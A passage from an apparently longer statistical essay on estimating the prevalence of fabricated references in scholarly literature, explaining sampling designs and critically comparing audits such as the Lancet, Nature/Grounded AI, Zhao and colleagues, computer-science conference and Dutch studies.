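[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For three documents in 1,000, this gives 0.10% to 0.88%.

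### When the sample contains no fabrications

A clean sample doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper 95% limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. Someone who checks 300 briefs and finds no invented cases can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but one brief in 200 could still be affected.

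Financial auditors use the same arithmetic for discovery sampling. The auditor chooses the highest acceptable error rate, say 5%, and draws just enough items that the sample would probably contain at least one error if the true rate were that high. For 95% confidence this takes 59 items, because 0.95^59 is slightly under 0.05. If all 59 are clean, the auditor accepts the records. If any contains an error, the rate may be above 5%, and the auditor looks further. A maximum of 1% requires 299 items, and 0.36% requires 831.

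These samples are much smaller than 13,800 because they only have to support a decision. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, ties the size of a sample to its objective and the efficiency of its design. Discovery sampling would suit a journal or law firm that wants to know whether it has a serious problem, but it would measure prevalence poorly.

Rejecting the records over a single error also raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 1%, well below the acceptable 5%, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. An auditor who expects a few errors can instead draw 93 items and accept the records if no more than one is wrong.

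### Sampling some groups more heavily

An auditor can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Stevenson explains that this works when documents within a group resemble each other more than they resemble documents in other groups. The auditor can also sample more heavily from groups where fabrications are likely, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its share of the full list.

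Suppose 10,000 papers in a literature of 100,000 belong to a risky group in which 2% contain a fabrication, and the rate among the other 90,000 is 0.2%. The true overall rate is 0.38%. An auditor who checks 1,000 papers from each group will find about 20 affected papers in the risky group and two in the other. Dividing 22 by 2,000 gives 1.1%, almost three times too high. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of the literature:

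0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%.

Sampling the risky group separately improves precision only slightly. Checking 2,000 papers drawn at random from the whole literature would give a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points. Taking 1,000 from each group would give 0.26, and the best split, about 520 risky papers and 1,480 others, would give 0.24. The gain is small because most papers are outside the risky group, so most of the uncertainty comes from them.

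Known risk factors are weaker than the one in this example. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the *Lancet* team found 16.7 fabrications per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. If the shares of affected papers differ by the same ratio, it would be best to sample review articles at about 1.25 times the rate of other papers, but this would barely improve precision.

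*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* (2026) proposes that journals deter authors from submitting invented references by spot-checking provisionally accepted manuscripts, some chosen at random and others because of warning signs such as an unusually long reference list. These checks could also be used to estimate how common invented references are, but only if every manuscript has some chance of being selected and the journal records that chance. If editors just pick whatever looks suspicious, the results can't be weighted afterwards to represent all the manuscripts.

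### Sampling references within documents

To estimate the share of references that are fabricated, an auditor might draw 50 papers and check all their references. That yields thousands of references, but they provide less information than the same number drawn independently, because an author who pastes in one invented reference has often pasted in several.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with animals in herds, and they measure the loss with the design effect:

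*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *b* is the number of items taken from each cluster, and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if items in the same cluster are no more alike than items in general and 1 if they are identical. An auditor has to multiply the sample size by *D* to get the precision of an independent sample. In Stevenson's example, a donor wants to know how many households still use a donated stove and visits all 75 households in each selected village. With a correlation of 0.20, *D* is 15.8, so the donor must visit 96 villages instead of the six that would be enough if households in the same village were independent.

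İlter's audit has a design effect too, because two papers contain most of the fabrications. The variance calculated from differences between papers is about five times the variance used for the published interval. The 9,012 references therefore provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, and the 95% interval widens from 0.08–0.25% to roughly 0.05–0.45%. The wider interval is also approximate, since it depends on only four affected papers.

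The correlation behind this is only about 0.02, but it has a large effect because the papers average 186 references each. If an auditor took five references from each paper, the design effect would be only about 1.1. Checking a few references in many papers is therefore a much better way to estimate the reference-level rate than checking whole lists in a few.

Checking only some of the references in each paper tends to underestimate the document-level rate, the share of papers with at least one fabrication. If a paper has one fabrication among 40 references, someone who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. With two fabrications, the chance of finding at least one is 44%. To estimate the document-level rate, an auditor should check the full list in each sampled paper or correct for the affected papers that a partial check would miss.

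### A cheap check on everything, then thorough checks on a sample

Two-phase sampling combines an automated check with hand checks. A program screens every document, and people then check a random sample of the flagged documents and another of the unflagged ones. If the program flags a share *F* of all documents, the estimate is

prevalence = *F* × (share of checked flagged documents with a fabrication) + (1 − *F*) × (share of checked unflagged documents with a fabrication).

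Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't need error rates from a separate test set, because the hand checks measure the program's errors on the documents being audited.

Suppose the program flags 5,000 of 100,000 papers. People check 500 of the flagged papers and confirm a fabrication in 30, or 6%, which implies 300 affected papers among all 5,000. They also check 2,000 of the 95,000 unflagged papers and find a fabrication in one, which implies 47.5 affected papers among all 95,000. The estimated total is therefore about 348 papers, or 0.35%. These 2,500 hand checks give a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 checks for the same precision.

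The method saves this much only if the program is good at finding affected papers. If it flagged just half of them, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the same 2,500 hand checks would make it only about as precise as 3,500 simple random checks would.

Dividing checks between flagged and unflagged cases is a standard problem in medicine, where a definitive test is often expensive. In *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues calculate the best division between people who test positive and people who test negative, and point out that the savings come from verifying fewer of the negatives. In the example above, the auditor would do best to check about 900 flagged papers (18% of them) and 1,600 unflagged ones (less than 2%).

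The unflagged papers still account for much of the uncertainty. With one affected paper found in the sample of 2,000, the 95% interval for the number affected among all 95,000 is almost none to about 265. The program's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from roughly 50% to nearly 100%. Even if all 2,000 had been clean, the upper limit from the rule of three would be about 140 affected papers.

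If an audit doesn't check a sample of the items it left unflagged, its count is only a lower bound, as Sakai and colleagues acknowledge about their own audit. Denny and colleagues found fabrications in 2.3% of 2026 papers at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, which is also a lower bound. Their program could not match 73,968 references to an ACM publication, and they looked further only at the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue. Most of the other 73,000 are probably real works from other publishers. But even if someone checked a random 1,000 of them and found no fabrications, there could still be about 220 among the 73,000, compared with the 30 the researchers confirmed in the whole audit.

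### The *Nature* and Grounded AI analysis

The best-known estimate for science as a whole comes from an incomplete two-phase design. *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software to publishers, for an article by Naddaf and Quill published in April 2026. Grounded AI randomly selected more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers for each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample came from Crossref and from Europe PMC, a collection of open-access biomedical research, and included journal articles, book chapters and conference papers.

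The company's program compared each reference with the closest match it could find, then gave each publication a risk score based on how many references had major problems and how typical those problems were of AI. To learn what is typical, the company had generated 20,000 papers with two AI models and recorded the citation errors in them.

The journalists then checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references led to real works. The other 13 were unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages and others because their errors looked like ordinary human mistakes.

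Naddaf and Quill divide the 65 by "some 4,000" publications and apply the result to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025:

65 / 4,000 = 1.6%

0.01625 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000.

They report this as "more than 110,000" and call it a rough estimate. The Wilson interval for 65 in 4,000 is 1.3% to 2.1%, or about 89,000 to 145,000 publications. That range accounts only for sampling error, which is one of the smaller uncertainties here.

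The calculation counts the 13 unclear publications, and all those that nobody checked by hand, as free of invalid references. So 1.6% is a minimum for the sample, provided that the 65 confirmations are right. If all 13 unclear publications had an invalid reference, the rate would be 1.95%.

The journalists did not check "a few hundred more" publications that the program identified as having some risk of hallucinated citations. The table shows what would happen if there were 300 of these publications.

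| Share of the 300 with an invalid reference | Affected publications in the sample | Rate | Scaled to 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 1.6% | 114,000 |
| 10% | 95 | 2.4% | 166,000 |
| 25% | 140 | 3.5% | 245,000 |
| 50% | 215 | 5.4% | 376,000 |

The share is probably lower than the 65% in the top 100, since the program gave these publications lower risk scores, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. The score rises with the number of problematic references, so a paper with one fabrication will tend to rank below one with several. In the *Lancet* audit, most affected papers had only one or two, and CIDRAP reports that 246 had three or more. If the same pattern holds here, many affected papers would be outside the top 100.

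The journalists could have narrowed the range considerably by checking a random 100 of these publications. They could also have checked some of the roughly 3,600 that the program classified as safe, though that would have taken more work. Even if they had checked a random 300 of those and found none affected, up to 36 of the 3,600 could still have been affected, enough to add 0.9 percentage points to the rate.

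The 1.6% is a minimum only for references that don't exist, and some of those may have nothing to do with AI. The analysis did not include a sample from before chatbots. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, says the problems in 2025 publications differ from those his team used to find. This supports blaming AI for many of them but doesn't show how many.

Applying the rate to all 7 million publications adds uncertainty. The sample contains equal numbers from each publisher, so a small publisher affects the average as much as a large one. Suppose one publisher produces half of the five companies' output and has a rate of 1.0%, while the other four have 1.8%. The equal sample would give 1.6%, but the correct overall rate would be 1.4%. Naddaf and Quill report no clear trend across publishers, so the actual error is probably modest, and anyone with each publisher's results and output could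 correct it.

Reweighting cannot correct for publishers missing from the sample. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-analytics company Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher, because large publishers have more resources for checking references. Some evidence suggests that their checks matter. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's other co-founder, says that the program flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work. But editors reject manuscripts for many other reasons and probably reject careless papers more often, so reference checks may explain only part of that difference.

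If the five publishers produced half of the 7 million publications, a rate of 1.6% would mean that about 56,000 of theirs were affected. The total for all publishers would be about 84,000 if the rate elsewhere were half as high, and 168,000 if it were twice as high.

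## Comparing today's unmatched references with the years before chatbots

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people died of the disease without a diagnosis, so statisticians estimated its toll from excess mortality, the number of deaths in a period minus the number expected from earlier years. This gives a rough count of the people the pandemic killed but doesn't identify them.

Auditors can estimate AI fabrications in the same way. Some references already failed to match any database record before chatbots existed. If that share has risen since, the rise is an estimate of what chatbots added:

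excess = (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate expected from the baseline) × number of references

Suppose authors cite a million references in a month, and 0.5% of them match nothing in the databases, compared with a baseline of 0.2%. The excess is 3,000 references. The other 2,000 are probably ordinary errors or works that the databases lack, and the estimate doesn't require identifying which ones they are.

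Papers from before chatbots show how often the checker raises false alarms, so this method, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, needs no separate test. But any error in the expected rate carries over in full to the estimate. If ordinary causes alone would have raised the unmatched rate to 0.3% by now, the excess in the example is 2,000 references instead of 3,000.

The method also needs a lot of references. If a conference has 200,000 references a year and a baseline of 0.2% unmatched, an ordinary year would have about 400 unmatched references. Chance alone could make two such years differ by about 55, so an excess below roughly 0.03% of all references would be hard to detect.

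### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the references in 2.5 million papers published since 2020 on arXiv, bioRxiv (a biology preprint server), SSRN (a repository for social science and law) and PubMed Central.

| Source | References | How the team obtained them | Estimated excess, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | LaTeX files, or PDFs where there were none | 0.39% |
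| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | Full text in XML | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | Crossref records, which exist for 57% of manuscripts | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | XML of a random 10% of openly licensed papers | 0.27% |

The team dropped the 18.2% of references that had no explicit title, which left about 91 million. They searched for each title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compared it with the 20 most similar results. A result counted as a match if the two titles differed by at most three single-character edits or by at most 10% of their combined length, or if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one.

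The team used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check whether each unmatched reference cited an academic work, and excluded news articles, theses, official reports and the like. They also used the model to extract titles again where the parser might have picked out the wrong words, then repeated the search. After these steps, 1.54% of references still had no match.

Finally, the team searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, or if at least three other documents cited or mentioned it. After this step, the unmatched rate was well under 1% for arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central, but higher for SSRN.

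These rules are more likely to let a fabrication pass as real than to flag a real paper as fake. "Deep learning" is the full title of a real paper, so an invented paper called "Deep learning for dental carbon accounting" would match if the search returned the real one. An invented paper would also pass once three other papers had cited it. But the three-mention rule also keeps some old human errors out of the unmatched count. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite the real paper AugMix under a wrong title, an error they traced to the "cite" button on the reviewing site OpenReview. Google Scholar lists 220 citations under that wrong title, so it would count as real.

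To estimate the excess, the team fitted a regression to the individual references:

*U* = *α* + *ε*ₜ + *γ*ⱼ + *η*

*U* is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. *γ*ⱼ accounts for the usual unmatched rate of each cited journal or conference *j*, and *η* is the remaining error. The estimate of interest, *ε*ₜ, is the difference between the unmatched rate in month *t* and the rate in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, for the same mix of cited venues.

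Holding the mix of venues constant matters because databases cover some venues much better than others. Suppose 0.1% of references to well-indexed journals and 1% of references to other venues are unmatched. If the other venues grow from 10% to 20% of all references, the overall unmatched rate rises from 0.19% to 0.28% even with no fabrications. The venue terms remove this rise, but they also remove some fabrications, because a journal that a chatbot invented will have a "usual" unmatched rate of 100%. For PubMed Central, the team also excluded every venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This removed many foreign-language journals with translated titles, along with any invented journals.

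The same subtraction lets the team describe the fabrications as a group without identifying individual ones. If the baseline is 0.1% and the excess is 0.3%, an unmatched reference has a 75% chance of being part of the excess. Suppose 40% of unmatched references named a traceable author before chatbots, and 25% do now. If 40% of the baseline references still do, the share *x* among the fabrications is given by 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × *x* = 25%, so *x* is 20%.

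### From monthly rates to 146,932

The team multiplied each month's excess rate by its number of references to get a monthly count of fabricated references. The data did not cover all of 2025 (the bioRxiv data stop in August), so they fitted an exponential curve to the counts to project the remaining months. The observed and projected counts add up to 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

The choice of curve affects this total only moderately. If counts grew by 10% a month until August and the curve extended that growth to December, the four projected months would make up 47% of the total. If growth had stopped in August, the total would be about 132,000, or 10% lower.

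Extending the curve into 2026 would be much riskier. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, reports that AI research tools with paper search almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify the citations with ordinary code. If authors switch to these tools, growth could slow or reverse. But the tools were already available in 2025, and the team saw no sign of a plateau.

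The rate for PubMed Central has a large effect on the total. The team's graph shows thousands of fabrications a month there, far more than a 10% sample could contain, so they must have scaled the sample up to the full collection, which has roughly 32 million references a year. At that size, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the rate would change the total by about 16,000. The total may also count some references twice, once in a bioRxiv preprint and again in the journal version in PubMed Central.

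### Which papers the excess is in

Most of the increase came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references. A journal that investigated only manuscripts with many bad references would therefore miss most of the affected manuscripts. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern at eight computer-science conferences, where about 89% of papers with an invalid citation had just one, although many of those citations were ordinary errors from before chatbots.

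The excess is also larger in subfields where authors seem to use AI more. Zhao and colleagues ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 127,182 arXiv abstracts and compared each subfield's average score with its excess rate. The correlation was 0.441, or 0.363 with a different detector. Differences in measured AI use therefore account for a modest 13% to 19% of the variation in excess rates among subfields, though errors in the detectors would weaken the correlation. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

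This is evidence against some innocent explanations, such as a general decline in database quality, which would not particularly affect papers written with AI. It is weaker evidence against slow indexing. Authors in fast-moving subfields such as machine learning probably use AI more and also cite newer work, which may not be indexed yet, so unmatched references could rise with AI use even if AI had invented nothing.

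### Would the baseline have stayed flat?

The estimate assumes that the unmatched rate would have stayed at its November 2022 level without chatbots. Nobody can observe that, but the rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, which gives the assumption some support. The rate rose steeply only from mid-2024, so any cause other than chatbots would need to have changed at about that time.

Random variation in the baseline month matters little. The PubMed Central sample has about 270,000 references a month, so if 0.1% were unmatched, the margin of error would be about 0.01 percentage points. A lasting change in ordinary errors or in database coverage could distort the comparison more.

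**Slow indexing** is the most serious threat, and it would make the excess too high. The team searched for all the references after the data ended, so the newest works cited in a 2021 paper had about four years to enter the databases, while those cited in an August 2025 paper had only months. Recent works also had less time to collect the three mentions that would get them accepted. The regression does not adjust for the age of the cited work.

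The effect could be large. Suppose 10% of the references in recent papers are to works less than a year old, and 2% of those works are not yet in any database, compared with 0.2% of older ones. The unmatched rate would then be 0.38% instead of 0.2%, even with no fabricated references. That difference of 0.18 percentage points is nearly as big as the whole estimate for bioRxiv.

An auditor could test whether slow indexing explains the excess of unmatched references by counting only references dated 2019 or earlier in both the 2022 and the 2025 papers. If the excess remained, slow indexing could not explain it. This count would miss part of the full excess, because chatbots also invent recent papers. The auditor could also search for the same unmatched references a year later, which would turn up genuine works that the databases had been slow to add but not most of the invented ones.

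Changes in citation habits could bias the estimate either way. Denny and colleagues found that reference lists have been getting longer, both in computing education and across the ACM's publications. If the added references are to more obscure works, the unmatched rate will rise for reasons other than fabrication. The venue terms correct for a shift towards poorly indexed venues, but not for a shift towards obscure works within the same venue.

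Better citation tools would have the opposite effect. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly rely on Google Scholar's "cite" button to prepare references. If more authors now copy references instead of typing them, they should make fewer typing errors, and the true baseline may have fallen. The method would then subtract too much and underestimate the number of fabrications.

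Comparing papers with reference lists of the same length would expose part of this problem. A more general check is to look at recent papers that show no sign of AI writing. Their unmatched rate should still be close to the rate from before chatbots. If it has risen almost as much as the rate in other recent papers, either unmatched references have become more common for reasons other than AI, or the detector is missing a lot of AI use.

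Growth in citations of web sources would make the excess too high. The team excluded non-academic sources, but GPT-4o-mini will have mistaken some of them for academic works. If it misclassifies 3% of non-academic references, and these grow from 5% to 8% of all references, the unmatched rate rises by 0.09 percentage points. The team could measure this error by having people label a sample of references from each year, or avoid most of it by repeating the analysis with only references that name a known journal.

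Such a shift is most likely on SSRN, because it has recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences. The team repeated the SSRN analysis with only social-science papers and found a similar rise. The influx therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, but social scientists could still have changed what they cite.

**Changes in parsing.** The unmatched rate would rise if a parser garbled more titles than it used to, and fall if it garbled fewer. The four sources supply references in different ways, and publishers can change their files at any time. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the extraction method matters by running three methods on the same 2,201 arXiv papers. Each pair of methods had in common between 85% and 94% of the references that either one extracted.

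They conclude that the choice of method makes little difference, but their test is too coarse to show that. The two methods that disagreed most differed on 17,250 references, far more than the roughly 440 fabrications those papers would contain at arXiv's estimated rate. A more useful test would compare the three methods' unmatched rates year by year.

The choice of file can also distort the reference count. For arXiv, the team used the formatted reference list that LaTeX generates for each paper. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) instead counted entries in authors' raw bibliography files. Florath warns that these files overstate the number of references because some authors include their whole reference database. The extra entries are mostly real works, so counting them would make the fabrication rate look too low.

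### The hand check and other evidence

The team also tested whether their matching thresholds had produced the rise. They loosened the limit on differences between titles from 10% to 15% and lowered the required number of mentions from three to two. The rise looked much the same. This test cannot rule out slow indexing, because a work missing from the databases will fail to match at any threshold.

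A manual check is more informative. Eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four platforms, all from the third quarter of 2025. If the baseline had stayed flat, the share of these references that did not exist should be close to the share that the regression attributes to the excess. The two shares agreed within the margin of error on every platform. If slow indexing or misread titles had caused much of the excess, the students should have found many more real works.

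If the students judged 70 of the 100 references from a platform non-existent, the 95% interval would run from 60% to 78%, so the true excess could be about 14% smaller or 12% larger than estimated. The students may also have mistaken some obscure real works for fabrications. Checking a similar sample from 2021 would show how many references in the baseline also did not exist.

Some of the excess may also be real works with badly garbled titles. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested language models by having them fill in missing citations, and examined 100 titles per model that matched nothing in a large database. For GPT-5.1, 28 were fabricated, 51 were garbled titles of real works, and 21 were the exact titles of real works. For the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were fabricated. Human authors probably correct some garbled titles before publication, so these shares don't carry over directly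 to published papers. But they show that even an excess caused entirely by AI could overstate the number of works that don't exist.

The excess also misses some fabrications, because a reference with a real title but invented authors counts as a match.

In November 2026, preLights, a site where biologists recommend preprints, featured Zhao and colleagues' work and still linked only to the 8 May preprint. Researchers who have published responses are cautious about the numbers but accept the trend. Denny and colleagues say such methods are powerful for showing large-scale changes but give "only broad estimates" of hallucination without careful checking by hand. Badalova and Mayr point to gaps in database coverage and to real works that no database lists. Both objections are good reasons to treat 146,932 as a rough figure, but neither explains why the rate rose when it did.

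Audits that check references one by one support the trend. Russinovich and colleagues found increases after ChatGPT's release at several leading computer-science conferences. Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 flagged citations by hand, which took 16 people about a month. They suggest that the share of papers with an invalid citation rose only in 2025 because chatbots had little effect on reference lists until AI agents began to write whole sections of papers.

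The share of papers with invalid citations rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. The excess of 0.72 percentage points represents 45% of the papers affected in 2025. Attributing all of that year's invalid citations to AI, rather than only the excess, would more than double the estimate.

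## What audits of published papers have found, and why their figures differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central papers from August 2025 alone contained 8,140 fabricated references. Maxim Topaz's team, which carried out the *Lancet* audit, searched 38 months of papers in much the same collection and found 4,046. Results from audits of other literatures also vary, ranging for 2025 and 2026 from one affected paper in several hundred to one in 27. Some of this variation is real, but much of it depends on which references each team could check and what it counted as a fabrication.

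### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz's team examined about 2.47 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to February 2026. The team's program could check only references with an identifier, which left out about 23% of the total and reduced it from 125.6 million to 97.1 million. Practical Neurology reports that the team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, while Badalova and Mayr say that a DOI was also enough.

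The program looked up each identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared the record with the reference in the paper. According to CIDRAP, mismatches then went through a series of filters meant to remove false alarms. At this stage the team used AI to tell fabrications from harmless differences, such as an abbreviated title. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

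The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

The twelvefold rise often cited in news reports appears to refer to the number of fabricated references rather than the share of papers affected. As Tay reads it, fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Fabricated references rose faster because each affected paper now contains about 1.6 of them, compared with 1.1 in 2023.

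The rates for review articles (16.7 per 10,000) and other papers (10.6) are probably counts of affected papers rather than fabricated references. Over the whole audit, there were 16.4 fabricated references and 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. For the two rates to average 16.4, about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews, whereas an average of 11.4 requires only 13%.

The team estimated the program's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be genuine. If these false alarms occur at a constant rate, there are about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. That is more than a third of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the early 2026 figure, so removing them would make the relative increase larger. The letter also reports a kappa of 0.71, which measures how much reviewers agreed beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is not the share of flags that reviewers confirmed.

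Many of the fabrications were convincing. The paper with 18 fabrications among its 30 checked references was a 2025 article on urinary diversion surgery. All 18 fitted its narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. Other cases look like the work of paper mills. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers with the same two core co-authors. Together, these papers had 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

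The sharpest increase came in mid-2024. The team thinks papers written with chatbots should have started to appear around then, since journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. They add that paper mills and changes in journal indexing may have contributed.

Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews in medicine, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". The team had validated its approach on 500 records, but she also wanted to know how it had designed the AI system and corrected the system's errors, and whether others could reproduce the results. Her objection is substantial because the count depends heavily on the filters, and nobody can judge how many fabrications the filters discarded without knowing how they work. Retraction Watch reports no reply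 from Topaz on this point.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it treats a passing reference the same as one that supports a paper's conclusions. He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real works a bigger problem. Topaz partly agrees about the distinction between passing and supporting references. He would retract a paper if the fabricated references were central to its conclusions, but would usually correct one with a couple of incidental fabrications. His team did not measure how many were central. Hosseini's objection concerns how much harm the 4,046 references do and doesn't affect the accuracy of the count.

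### Audits of computer-science conferences

Auditors of computer-science papers have found much higher rates. Sakai and colleagues examined three computational-linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 0.28% of papers in 2024 (20 papers) and 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers). The rate also rose during 2025, from 1.8% at NAACL to 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three. About half of the affected NAACL papers were workshop papers. Among main-conference papers, the rate rose from 0.8% at NAACL to 3.3% at EMNLP.

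Counting only the automated flags would have missed most of this increase. The program flagged 14.3% of papers in 2024 and 18.1% in 2025, a rise of about a quarter. But the researchers confirmed a fabrication in 2% of the flagged papers from 2024, compared with 14% of those from 2025. An auditor who measured the share of flags that were confirmed in one year and applied it to the other would have missed a ninefold rise in the share of papers with confirmed fabrications. The confirmed figures are also too low, because the program only considered references that mentioned arXiv or a computational-linguistics venue.

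Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four unnamed high-performance computing conferences. Their program flagged every reference without an exact match in the databases it searched, usually five to ten per paper. The researchers then checked each flagged reference by hand, looking at the cited pages of the journal or proceedings if necessary. They found no "mysterious" citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). For some of the 38, the listed authors did publish a similar paper at the cited location under a differently worded title, so somewhat fewer than 38 refer to works that don't exist.

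One of the mysterious citations matched the title of a paper on ResearchGate, a site that does not check uploads. Somebody had uploaded the paper on the day of the citing conference's submission deadline. It had empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and 40 similar papers have since appeared on the same profile. An automated check that accepts any matching title on the web would have passed this reference.

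In computing education, Denny and colleagues found most of their 30 fabricated references at one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, where the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One careless author can greatly affect counts this small, and a single paper at another conference, UKICER, contained seven of the 30. One fabricated reference has the correct title, venue and DOI of a real paper about AI code generation but attributes it to three prominent researchers who didn't write it. The *Lancet* team and Zhao and colleagues would both have counted that reference as genuine, because they used the title to judge whether a reference existed.

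Xu and colleagues checked the largest set of computer-science papers, 56,381 from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. They confirmed 739 invalid citations, of which 136 were to real works with seriously wrong details. Excluding these lowers the share of papers with an invalid citation from 1.07% to 0.86%. Some of the citations they could not trace look like typical chatbot output, such as a 2023 article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson". Others appeared before ChatGPT, including a 2022 security paper's citation of "Heimdallr", which is not in the proceedings of the 2021 conference given as its source.

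Results can differ greatly even for a single conference. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero confirmed at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, or 1.1%. Russinovich and colleagues, who also counted references with wrong author lists, found two or more likely fabrications in about 5% of papers.

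### The Dutch audit

The weekly magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School audited open-access publications by researchers at Dutch universities. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) describes the method. The team found 196,717 publications from January 2023 to February 2026 and could analyse 136,471 of them. A program looked up each reference's DOI, then searched four databases for the title. An AI model with web search looked for the remaining references, but it could only mark a reference as real, not as fabricated.

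People then checked the articles that still had at least two untraceable references. Fewer than one in ten of the references they examined were fabricated. The rest included works from before the internet, translated titles, forthcoming articles and chapters behind paywalls. The team also left out references in which everything but the title was correct. They asked some of the researchers involved and found that the cause was often a technical problem, such as an error in reference-management software.

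Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports 748 confirmed fabricated references in 208 journal articles, or roughly one article in 550. The rate rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026. Of the affected articles, 72% appeared in journals that a Norwegian register recognises as scholarly.

The affected articles had 3.6 fabricated references on average, compared with 1.4 in the *Lancet* audit. The requirement of at least two untraceable references probably explains much of this difference, because it excluded articles whose only untraceable reference was a fabrication. An article with one fabrication could still qualify if it also cited a real work that couldn't be traced. But the requirement must have excluded many affected articles, since about 89% of the papers in which Xu and colleagues found an invalid citation had only one.

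The Dutch program also accepted any reference whose DOI existed, even if the DOI belonged to a different work. The *Lancet* program looked for those mismatches but excluded references without identifiers, so the two audits caught mostly different kinds of fabrication. In early 2026 the *Lancet* rate was 0.36% of papers and the Dutch rate was 0.5%. If both rates applied to the same literature, between 0.5% and 0.86% of papers would be affected, depending on how many had both kinds, not counting fabrications that both methods miss. The comparison is rough because the *Lancet* audit covers biomedicine worldwide, while the Dutch one covers all fields in one country.

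### The audits side by side

The table also includes the *Nature* analysis by Naddaf and Quill. It leaves out the 17% figure that *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* withdrew.

| Audit | Population | Period | Unit | What counted | Hand checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers | 2023 to February 2026 | Papers | Identifier leads elsewhere and no database has the title | Validation on 500 records | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
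| Zhao and colleagues | 374,807 papers from PubMed Central | 2020 to August 2025 | References | Unmatched titles above the 2022 baseline | 100 unmatched references | 0.27% in August 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five publishers | 2025 | Papers | Work does not seem to exist | The 100 riskiest publications | At least 1.6% |
| Veerbeek | 136,471 publications with Dutch authors | 2023 to February 2026 | Papers | Untraceable title and no such work at the cited location | Articles with two or more untraceable references | 0.07% in 2023, 0.5% in 2026 |
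| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 computational-linguistics papers | 2024 and 2025 | Papers | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | Every flagged paper, up to the first fabrication | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
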